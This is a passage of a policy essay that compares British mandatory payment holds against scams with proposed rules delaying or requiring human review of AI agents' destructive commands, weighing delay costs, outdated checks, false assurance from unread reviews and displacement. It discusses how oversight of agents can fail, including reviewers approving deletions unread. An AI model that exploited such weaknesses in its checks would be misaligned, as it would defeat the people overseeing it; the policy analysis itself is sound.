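Mandatory holds also delay people who have done nothing wrong. The British figures for 2023 imply an average loss of about £2,000 per scam. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments, 100 of which are scams, and stops half of those scams. It prevents about £100,000 in losses but delays 900 legitimate payments. The holds are therefore worthwhile only if a delay costs an innocent customer less than about £111 on average. Delaying payment for a new sofa probably costs less than that, but delaying a house purchase or a company's payroll could cost far more, and customers are legally entitled to compensation only for interest and charges. One firm told Frontier Economics that it was "stuck between a rock and a hard place" over business customers who needed to pay their staff. Consumers seem to have minded less, and the ombudsman reported relatively few complaints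 about delays.

A law can also keep a method in use after a better one appears. In Anthropic's experiment, software stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A statute that required human approval for each command could force companies to keep the weaker check, and perhaps to spend less on the stronger one. The FCA faced a smaller version of this problem with its guidance. Its draft listed signs of fraud, but banks objected that the list would go out of date and would encourage them to delay any payment that matched it. The FCA replaced the list with general principles. Principles last longer, but compliance with them is harder to check, and a very general one, such as Article 14, can leave much undecided.

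This objection applies most to a fixed time or a cap. It applies less to a catch rate if the clause counts harmful actions stopped by any means, including software. A 30-day recovery period is also unlikely to become obsolete soon.

False assurance is a more serious problem, in my judgement at least as serious as cost.

A company that obeys a ten-minute rule can tell customers, courts and its own board that a human reviewed every deletion, even if nobody read any of them. Htin notes that a Texas law already protects AI developers from liability if they follow a recognised risk-management framework. If a legislature gave the same protection to anyone with a ten-minute hold, it would reward companies for waiting whether or not reviewers caught anything, so this protection should depend on test results.

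The last objection is that a delay helps those the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics found that losses from scams involving international payments, which British banks don't have to reimburse, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. It couldn't tell how much of the rise came from criminals moving away from domestic payments, but most of the people it interviewed thought some of it did. The rise was smaller than the £73 million fall in losses from domestic scams, so the policy probably helped overall.

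For AI agents, the equivalent would be a customer who moves to a cloud provider in a country that doesn't require a recovery period, or an attacker whose own agents never wait. A law can deal with the customer's move by applying to any provider that serves local customers. It can't make attackers wait, so defenders still need to be able to act at once when their action is easy to undo.
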